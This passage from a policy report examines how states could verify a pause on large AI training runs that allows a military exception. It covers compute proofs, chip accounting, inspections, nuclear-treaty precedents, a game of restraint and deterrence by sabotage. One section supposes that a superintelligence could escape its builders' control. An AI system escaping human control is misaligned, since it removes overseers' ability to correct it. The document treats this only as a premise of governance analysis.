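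These proofs are still extremely slow. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip would need roughly 0.4 seconds to run the pass without the proof, so proving it takes about 1,900 times as long. At that ratio, proving one of Norland's ten-minute segments would occupy all 4,000 chips for two weeks, and proving 60 segments would take more than two years. The true ratio could be lower, because proving time grows more slowly than model size, or higher, because training involves more steps than a single pass.

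The computing needed to check how a state uses finished models is already manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, the rival could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

| Method | What the rival learns | What it proves | What the owner must trust | Maturity |
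| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments | Number and timing of records | The records have not changed | The hash function | In everyday use |
| Random reruns | Pass or fail | The sampled segments are genuine | A sealed room with a rival's computer in it | Pilot projects |
| Power sensors | When the chips are busy and the broad type of work | The activity resembles the declared work | The sensor and its wiring | Tests on single chips |
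| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | The records match the traffic | The device sends only hashes | Designs and a pilot |
| Attesting hardware | The facts agreed in advance | Which code ran on those chips | The maker of the chip or guarantee processor | On sale for ordinary security, not ready for rival states |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The statement, and often the architecture | The statement is true of the committed records | Mathematics and its own software | Works for running models, too slow for training |

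### Prototypes and timetables

Several groups started building parts of this in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of the projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, which is sensible because the builders of a security system are usually poor judges of it.

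*Fides*, an open-source project, simulates the same approach in software. In its demonstration, a dishonest data centre adds one training step to each period of permitted work. Spot checks have about a 46 per cent chance of catching it in any one period and a more than 99.7 per cent chance over ten. *Fides* also reports that, by Amodo's own grades, most of the 17 pieces of engineering that a full system needs had either not been started or were not on track.

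Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated how two parties could both inspect a piece of code before letting it run on private material. The parties can check that the program keeps nothing except the agreed answer, whereas a human inspector would remember what was on the screen.

Estimates of when these methods could be ready vary. The AI Futures Project, which in July published a plan for a deal between the United States and China, allows one to two years to develop the technology, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted in its 2024 edition that most methods would need years of research, but added that more access can often replace better technology. Inspectors allowed to enter a data centre, count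 the chips and install cameras could start immediately. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed more than 20 mechanisms and interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress, but that methods relying on people are available now. There is also no agreed package of methods yet. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four include cryptographic proofs of training and three include reruns.

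None of these groups has publicly reported a trial at a classified military site, where a trial would be much harder than at a research cluster. Cankaya's design needs continuous records of who enters the building and what equipment they handle, rival-supplied sensors to detect hidden radio signals, and guards around the perimeter. Cankaya does not settle which procedure for moving secret data the responsible authorities would accept. Baker and colleagues mention limits on military models as a possible use of their methods, but add that small models, which their methods might miss, may be enough for narrow military tasks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face "severe political challenges". Norland has one advantage, because its data centre does not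 move and inspectors need not follow its model onto a battlefield.

### Warheads behind an information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for much longer. In 1967 the United States gave mock inspectors several levels of access to watch real and fake warheads being dismantled at its weapons plants. Greater access made them better at spotting the fakes but also exposed more classified information.

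An information barrier is meant to avoid that trade-off. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a simple computer compares the measurement with agreed values, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Cankaya cites two American systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET ran jointly written software on hardware that both sides could inspect fully, and TRIS used custom hardware for one specific comparison. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a barrier to Russian visitors, using a real plutonium weapon component. The lights worked, and the visitors saw no secret data.

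Britain and Norway then built a barrier together. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the owners of a nuclear weapon, British officials played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The inspectors could follow the object through a mock dismantling while their hosts kept the sensitive parts covered. Giving both sides confidence in the equipment proved harder, because the owner fears that the device records too much and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to give a passing result. As Cankaya reads this history, three decades of work have not produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very simple chip. Cankaya's design therefore gives each side its own computer.

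A warhead is also easier to test than a training run. The barrier only has to establish a few physical facts, such as whether the container holds plutonium of the right type and mass. Some facts about Norland's run are almost as simple. The sealed computers could give a separate yes or no on whether the run used no more than 10^25 FLOP, whether it started from scratch, and whether it stopped by 13 May. If the treaty required the size of the run to be reasonable for its purpose, there would be no agreed value to compare it with, and the light would reflect someone's judgement.

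### Managed access under the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a less technical approach. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and restrict what inspectors sample. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or admit only one member of the team. But a host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspected violation in some other way.

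Before the treaty existed, Britain tested this approach by holding practice inspections at its own military sites, some of them very secret. The inspections began in the late 1980s, and Britain reported that hosts could usually show far more than they had first expected without revealing anything important. Preparation made a large difference, because staff had to know in advance what was really secret and what was merely unfamiliar to outsiders. However, the hosts wanted the trials to succeed, and the inspectors were on the same side.

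At N7, managed access would work best for physical facts. Norland could switch off every screen, hide the labels on the servers and still let inspectors count 4,000 chips and trace the cables to check that none led to another cluster. Inspectors could also choose racks at random and open them. This would reveal little beyond what was already on the form. Inspectors would not learn what the chips had computed, so they would also need reruns.

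### Accounting for chips

To rule out an undeclared run, Norland would have to prove that none exists anywhere on its territory or under its control abroad. A state can spread a training run over several smaller data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, none of which would look remarkable by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors can count the chips as they leave the few factories that make them and follow them to a declared site.

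The number of chips produced should equal the number declared plus the number destroyed. Establishing the initial count is harder than updating it, because companies have sold millions of chips that nobody was tracking, and smugglers have moved some of them. The AI Futures Project's plan assumes that the two governments can track 98.5 per cent of chips, which would leave 15,000 unaccounted for out of every million H100-equivalents in the world. A state that had collected 15,000 in one place could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about two days.

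At plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, a small percentage error in the IAEA's accounting can hide enough plutonium for a bomb. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes a year, so an error of one per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in acid, since each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But the number of chips in the world is still growing quickly, so the same percentage error could hide more and more of them.

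### Satellites, power data and the size of a hidden cluster

Satellites can spot a large building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and electricity records can show that it is in use. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers, network and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 14 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from a determined intelligence service. A cluster of 1,000 would need only about 1.4 megawatts, similar to a hospital. Neither satellite images nor electricity records distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

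| Hidden cluster | Approximate power | Published view of the chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 H100-equivalents | 11 kilowatts | Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1.4 megawatts | Scher and colleagues are unsure |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 14 megawatts | Scher and colleagues think intelligence services probably can |

These are informed guesses that nobody has tested, but they suggest that the MIRI draft bans more than anyone can reliably detect, because 1,000 chips could pass its limit in 29 days. The methods in the RAND paper would not close the gap completely, because they are meant for computation that uses thousands of chips for months. A moratorium with a higher limit would be easier to verify but would allow more capable models.

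Small clusters also matter because a state could use them to keep improving its algorithms, and so get more from its exempt run or from a hidden one. Scher cites research which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Satellites would not detect a cluster that small.

Scher and colleagues propose finding hidden chips by combining sources such as sales records, compulsory reporting, power data and state intelligence. Scher points out that arms treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to use its own satellites and other national technical means, and forbade the other side to interfere with them. A moratorium should include the same protection. It would be more important for AI than for missiles, because chips and data centres are the only parts of an AI project with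 much of a physical footprint.

### People who know about the run

Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering look the most promising of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue for exposing secret projects, and neither needs new technology. Scher suggests large rewards, modelled on an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a military laboratory could care more about asylum for their family than about money.

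The formula for random reruns can also give a rough estimate of how likely insiders are to expose a secret run. If each person who knew about the run independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 such people would be exposed with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. With 50 people, the probability would be about 39 per cent. Real insiders do not act independently, because an army selects people who keep secrets, punishes those who do not and may tell its staff that the treaty permits their work. Baker and colleagues rightly call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

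Automation could weaken this method further. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement enters into force. A secret project might then need many chips but only a few people, leaving fewer who could have second thoughts.

Inspectors can also interview researchers and officials, as the chemical treaty already allows them to do with staff at a site. Scher estimates that the people able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of. If several leading specialists left their jobs and nobody could explain where they had gone, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. An official from the researcher's country might have to sit in to prevent abuse, but this would also discourage frank answers. Lie detectors would add little because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening,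 although Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

None of these methods has to be perfect. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the aim should be to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. Suppose that chip accounts, satellites and insiders each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run. The probability that the run stayed hidden would be 0.6^3, or about 22 per cent. At that probability, a government that fears its rival's programme twice as much as it values its own would have reason to give up its exception. But nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they are probably not independent, because a state that is good at hiding a building is likely to be good at keeping its staff quiet too.

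### Inspecting a suspected site

A challenge inspection can produce evidence about a suspected run if someone already knows where to look. Inspectors at a suspected building only have to find out whether it contains a large cluster of AI chips, which is a much narrower question than whether a whole country is hiding a run. They can learn a good deal from the size of the building's power supply and cooling system without reading any documents, and a military host could keep almost everything else covered.

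Quick access for inspectors matters more for stopping a run than for finding chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. In that time, a run on 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit, but removing the chips and their cooling equipment without satellites noticing would be difficult. The draft's 24-hour deadline for access would leave even less time to move them. A cluster of a few hundred chips would be much easier to move.

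Scher recommends the Chemical Weapons Convention's right of short-notice inspection as a model for AI. But no state has ever used that right, so the treaty's rules on managed access have never been tested on a host that was accused of cheating and wanted the inspectors to fail.

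## Keeping one state's exception from ending the moratorium

Suppose Norland files its form, trains its cyber model within the allowance and lets inspectors confirm every figure. It has kept to the treaty, but the moratorium might still end. The other governments hold back only while they expect the rest to do the same, and Norland's model may change that expectation.

### Why defensive steps alarm a rival

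The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where no higher authority protects groups from one another, each group gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, so they gather power too, even if nobody wants a war.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty, which implied that any Soviet objection was a sign of guilt. Norland could easily reason the same way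 about a rival that objected to its cyber model.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether preparing to defend looks different from preparing to attack.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence looks like attack | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but all states may be able to feel safe |
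| Defence looks different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

AI training seems to belong in the top row, where offense and defense can't be told apart. Jervis's clearest examples of defensive weapons are immobile ones, such as forts, because they cannot occupy another state's land. A model can be used anywhere, and one that finds flaws in Norland's software will also find them in a rival's copy of the same software.

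Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence project would need such large data centres that outsiders could tell it from ordinary civilian AI, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. But an exempt run is by definition a large military run, so recognising one would not reassure a rival.

It is less clear which column AI belongs in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI will help attackers to invent biological weapons or to find the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. The paper adds that governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A government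 that is unsure which column it is in will probably plan for the worse one.

### A game of restraint

Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. All the hunters would rather share a stag than eat anything else, but they catch it only if everyone stays in position. A hunter who expects another to run after a rabbit will therefore go after one too. Two rival states under a moratorium may be in a similar position. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth this much to each of them:

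| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State trains | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the state's own estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, and training is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The state should hold back when

4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ 2/3.

At *q* = 0.8, holding back is worth 3.2 and training 2.8, so the moratorium holds. Suppose the rival then invokes a lawful exception and *q* falls to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and training 2.6, so the state starts to train. This gives its rival even more reason to train, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. Neither has broken the treaty, because the state can invoke the exception too.

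A lawful run lowers *q* to the extent that a state planning to race is more likely to carry one out than an honest state. At *q* = 0.8, the odds that the rival is honest are four to one, and restraint needs odds of at least two to one. Restraint therefore survives an invocation only if a state planning to race is at most twice as likely as an honest state to invoke the exception. (A fall in *q* to 0.6 means it is about 2.7 times as likely.) Drafters can lower this ratio by requiring a state to first prove an outside event, such as the discovery of a hidden cluster. Honest and dishonest states will then qualify about equally often, so an invocation will reveal little about the state's intentions. If a bare claim of necessity is enough, the states that wanted to train anyway will use the exception most.

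When more than two states take part, the moratorium depends most on the most nervous one. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island, could wait to see how a threat developed, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt that it had to react early. Suppose a third state has the same payoffs as before, except that being left behind is worse for it, at −1. It will hold back only if *q* is at least three-quarters. An invocation that lowers everyone's estimate to 0.7 would leave the two large powers in the moratorium but drive the third state out. Its departure could then push their estimates below their own threshold of two-thirds.

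These payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Katzke and Futerman use 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 per cent chance that its rival will, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would not change that.

But a government might prefer training alone to mutual restraint. If training while the rival holds back is worth 5 rather than 3, training is the better choice at every value of *q*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't save the moratorium by itself. Jervis notes that cooperation is still possible if the game repeats indefinitely, because each side can respond to cheating in later rounds. Repetition helps less if a government thinks one successful training run could decide the contest.

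### When a government fears its own superintelligence

If a government comes to believe that any superintelligence would probably escape control, whoever built it, then winning the race is barely better than losing it. If it values training alone at 1 and training by both sides at 0.5, it should hold back whenever *q*, the probability that its rival holds back, is at least one-seventh (about 14 per cent). If it thinks training by both sides is just as bad as being left behind, it should hold back whatever its rival does.

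However, a moderate fear of losing control of a superintelligence may not be enough to stop a state from building one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers just as bad. An American government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

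Fear of superintelligence may discourage the largest training runs but not the ones that an exception is most likely to cover. A cyber model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses far less training compute than the largest existing models, so even a government that dreads superintelligence may consider it safe to build. Each such run could still alarm a rival into training something larger.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

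The closest historical test of the game is the pause in nuclear testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. On 31 March 1958, having just finished a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop, but reserved the right to resume if the others carried on. They did. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, and exploded two more devices on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its pledge, but he kept to it anyway, and the Soviet tests then stopped.

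The pause in nuclear testing relied on public declarations, without a treaty or inspectors. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower said the United States would be free to test from the new year, but he promised to announce any resumption beforehand. In effect he claimed an exception without using it, and the pause lasted another 20 months.

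American scientists used a smaller exception in secret. From January 1960 they carried out about 35 experiments at Los Alamos to check that an accident could not set off a warhead. Each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and the government decided that they did not count as weapon tests. The Soviet Union had no way to detect the experiments, and might well have disagreed with that decision if it had found out.

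France had not promised to stop testing, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The public announcement on 30 August blamed Western war preparations during the Berlin crisis, as well as the French tests, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, but it took until April 1962 to restart atmospheric tests. In March 1962 President Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

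This history fits the stag hunt only in part. The French tests and Eisenhower's declaration should have weakened Soviet trust, yet the pause survived them for well over a year. The Soviet Union seems to have resumed mainly because it wanted to test, including a bomb of about 50 megatons, and that motive is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Its secret preparations gave it a head start. In a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury warned that a state can observe a moratorium while it builds up the means to end it. Under a training moratorium, the equivalent preparations would be stockpiling chips, collecting data and testing code on small clusters.

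### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A dispute over a Soviet radar ended better. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. It allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

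The United States called the radar a violation but stayed in the treaty and kept raising the matter. The Soviet Union complained in return about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let a group of American congressmen and experts photograph the unfinished building, and the next month it halted construction. In 1989 it agreed to demolish the radar, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The radar was probably meant for early warning. The Soviet military had put it where the treaty didn't allow because building in the far north would have cost more.

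The United States could be patient for six years because the radar was useless until it was finished, satellites could watch every stage, and one radar would not have stopped American missiles launched from submarines. In the game's terms, the United States would have lost little by being left behind. Demolishing the radar also let the Soviet Union return to compliance in a way everyone could see. A training run, by contrast, can finish in 90 days, and no satellite can show that a state has deleted the model. The parties to a moratorium would therefore need to settle most of their questions before the run starts.

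### The first days after an invocation

Norland's form gives 14 days' notice and a run of 73 days. A procedure for that period might look like this:

| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Norland files its notice and a standstill begins |
| 2 | The other parties have sent their questions |
| 7 | Norland has answered, and inspectors have counted the chips |
| 14 | The run may start, unless an agreed warning sign extends the standstill once, by seven days |
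| 14–87 | Norland trains in stages, and a rival may file a matching run |
| After 87 | Facility N7 returns to ordinary inspection |

Notice before the run makes it less likely that a rival will discover the run and assume the worst. But a nervous government might spend the 14 days preparing a run of its own. Norland might also claim that its emergency can't wait. If the treaty lets states skip the notice in urgent cases, they will call most cases urgent. A state could also file notices constantly, until nobody pays attention to them.

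During consultations, the other parties can ask why Norland needs 10^25 FLOP and what would make it stop. The ABM Treaty had a standing commission for such questions, which met in private so that neither side had to defend itself in public. American and Soviet officials still argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years. A short deadline for answers prevents such delays but makes rushed or evasive replies more likely. Rivals may also ask questions mainly to learn Norland's secrets, and Norland may treat every question as spying.

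During the standstill, no party, including Norland, may start a run above the limit. In two weeks, Norland would lose about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training on its 4,000 chips, which is tolerable unless it faces an attack. But a rival that cheated with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time. The other parties might also try to prolong the standstill until it became a veto, so it should expire automatically. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing use, that would slow or pause development. Such a sign could justify the single extension, although the parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as unusual.

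Norland could then train in ten stages of 10^24 FLOP, each lasting about a week, with an inspection of the chips and records before the next. Jervis suggests splitting a large transaction into small ones so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it has not. But the stages add up to one model, so a state could comply for nine weeks and then refuse the last inspection with nine-tenths of the training done.

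A matched response would let a rival carry out one exempt run of the same size, under the same inspections, which could keep the rival in the treaty. If the right to match raises the value of being left behind from 0 to 1, the threshold in the game drops from two-thirds to one-half, and a state that puts *q* at 0.6 keeps to the moratorium. But if every party matched, there would be a dozen exempt models instead of one. The treaty would have to specify that a matching run does not entitle anyone to a further match. Equal FLOP might also produce unequal models, since one laboratory may have better algorithms.

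Limited responses that involve no training are safer but weaker. In 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States withheld some of the data the treaty required it to share and called the step proportionate and reversible. That kept the dispute limited, but Russia had not resumed inspections when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Norland could also make its rival less vulnerable. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to panic. Similarly, Norland could share fixes for the flaws its model finds in widely used civilian software. Its spies would object, since they might want to exploit those flaws, and the rival might suspect that Norland had kept the most useful flaws secret.

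If something unexpected happens, such as a power failure that delays the run past 13 May, Norland should report it through an incident channel before inspectors discover it. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve this purpose if the two countries agreed on what to report. An incident channel also requires the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also distrust a message because it came at a convenient moment.

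To return to compliance, Norland would have to stop on the agreed date, put the chips back under ordinary inspection and record the run against its allowance. The parties could bar Norland from another exempt run for several years, so that one emergency does not become a permanent programme. Norland would still have the model, and a rival would have to decide whether to accept that. Norland might also claim that the emergency had not ended. A fixed end date avoids that dispute, but it encourages Norland to file for another exception.

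### Suspending the treaty for breach

If Norland goes beyond its exception, another possible response is to suspend or end the treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a material breach can justify this. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision essential to its purpose. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

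If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. With more parties, there are three possibilities:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

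The last rule suits arms control, where one state's cheating can endanger all the others. Under a training moratorium, it would also be the most dangerous rule, because any member could use it to start training. That member's training run would then further lower the others' confidence.

Article 60 does not help a state that fears a lawful run. If the exception covers Norland's model, there is no breach, and a worried rival can only invoke the exception too or withdraw. If the exception is self-judging, the rival could hardly ever show that it did not apply. Preparing for a breach does not count as one either. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had ended the treaty in May 1992, while Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river, but Czechoslovakia did not divert it until October.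 The Court held that Hungary had acted too early. By the same logic, a state that found a rival installing chips for a forbidden run might have to wait for the run to begin, unless the treaty also banned the preparations.

The convention's timetable is also too slow. A state must normally give three months' notice before suspending a treaty, except in cases of special urgency, and Norland's whole run would be over by then. But a treaty may set its own rules on breach, so a moratorium could allow a shorter notice period and a narrower remedy. For example, it could let the injured state suspend its declarations to the offender while the ban on training stays in force.

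Suspending a treaty often leads to its end. In February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing a banned Russian missile, and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the charge but suspended the treaty too, and it ended six months later. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States warned in 1988 that it might declare a material breach but never did, so the treaty stayed in force and the Soviet Union could return to compliance.

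### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely less on legal remedies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they base a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that expectation. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters nuclear attack by making retaliation certain. Under MAIM, states would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.

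A threat of this kind lowers the payoff from training. If sabotage cut a state's payoff from 3 to 1 when it trains alone, and from 2 to 1 when both states train, the state would hold back whenever it thought its rival was at least 25 per cent likely to do the same. The critics doubt that sabotage would work that well. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a developer whose run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

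Deterrence also needs a clear line that others can see a state crossing. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, which he expects to take months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that this leaves very little time to react, and that developers can approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, agree that the line is unclear and add that a rival may not see the project at all. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also makes this last objection.

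The threat may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might be too frightened to sabotage an American project, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. They allow that either might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman worry that a limited attack may look containable and therefore more tempting.

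Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that superpowers will be tempted to sabotage anyway, and that the task is to make this stabilising. This is a fair point, since a government that would never order a missile strike might still order a covert cyberattack on a data centre.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. A moratorium could draw such a line by banning any large cluster that a state has not declared. A security exception would blur that line if a state could declare a cluster exempt after its rival had found it. To keep the line clear, the treaty would have to deny the exception to any training run that the state had not announced in advance.

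Declared runs have the opposite problem, because a saboteur can learn from the form where and when to strike. If a rival secretly slowed the chips, the run might continue past 13 May, and Norland would appear to be breaking its own declaration. The parties could promise not to interfere with a declared run while its inspections are going well, as arms treaties have forbidden interference with satellites. The promise would be hard to enforce because covert sabotage would be hard to prove. But without it, a state that expected sabotage would have good reason not to declare its run.

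## Drafting the clause: four versions tested on one case

Norland could file its form only because its treaty allowed exempt runs of up to 10^25 FLOP. Under other wordings it might have had nothing to file, or the run might have been illegal. The four illustrative clauses below run from loosest to strictest. None comes from a real treaty.

> Clause A (illustration). This Agreement does not apply to activities carried out by or for a Party's armed forces or intelligence services.

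> Clause B (illustration). A Party may conduct any training run that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, seven days after notifying the other Parties.

> Clause C (illustration).
> 1. A Party may conduct a training run above the limit only to find and repair flaws in software, to detect biological or chemical attacks, or to test the safety of existing AI models.
> 2. The model's total training, including that of any model it builds on, does not exceed 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The run uses no more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and lasts no more than 15 days. A Party conducts no more than one such run in two years.
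> 3. The Party files a confidential declaration at least 14 days before the run. The run may then start unless the technical body finds that it does not meet paragraphs 1 and 2. No Party may veto that finding. Days on which the Party refuses inspectors access do not count toward the 14 days.
> 4. If inspectors find more chips or more computation than the Party declared, or lose access to the site, the Party stops the run and switches off the chips.

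> Clause D (illustration). No Party conducts a training run above the limit for any purpose. A Party may designate facilities with no more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total as sensitive. The technical body uses automated checks at these facilities where it can, and foreign inspectors enter only to establish what those checks cannot.

Clause A follows the European AI texts. Clause B uses the words "it considers necessary" from trade law but drops the list of circumstances that caused the United States to lose its steel case. Clause C combines purposes and quantities, as the chemical treaty does, and clause D uses the inspections from the MIRI draft.

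### Gentler inspection in the MIRI draft

Article VII of the MIRI draft covers checks on what chips are doing. Under paragraph 5, the technical body varies its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sub-paragraph adds that more sensitive sites might get more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security rules for those who do enter. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version that has the general rule but not the sub-paragraph. It was published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence.

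Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. First, a large site that used to train frontier models could contribute more to a forbidden run, so it may need closer monitoring. Second, armies and intelligence agencies may not want anyone to monitor their data centres, some of which exceed 16 H100-equivalents but do nothing related to AI. Less intrusive checks would make the agreement easier for them to accept, though inspectors would still have to establish that no dangerous AI work was happening there. Scher and colleagues also worry that different rules for different sites could seem unfair to states and make the agreement less viable.

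That worry seems justified. The paragraph does not specify who decides that a site is sensitive. Presumably the technical body would, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. Either of those countries, but not Japan or India, could therefore probably block an inspection method it disliked at its own sites. In the earlier version, a council of 15 states would have settled such questions by majority vote. The draft also does not limit the number of sensitive sites, which is why clause D caps the chips they may hold.

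Paragraph 5 protects secrets less than a defence ministry might hope. It loosens the checks on how a site uses its chips but leaves in place the separate rules in Article IV, which would still give foreign inspectors access to an agency's training data. So the paragraph mainly helps sites that do not train large models.

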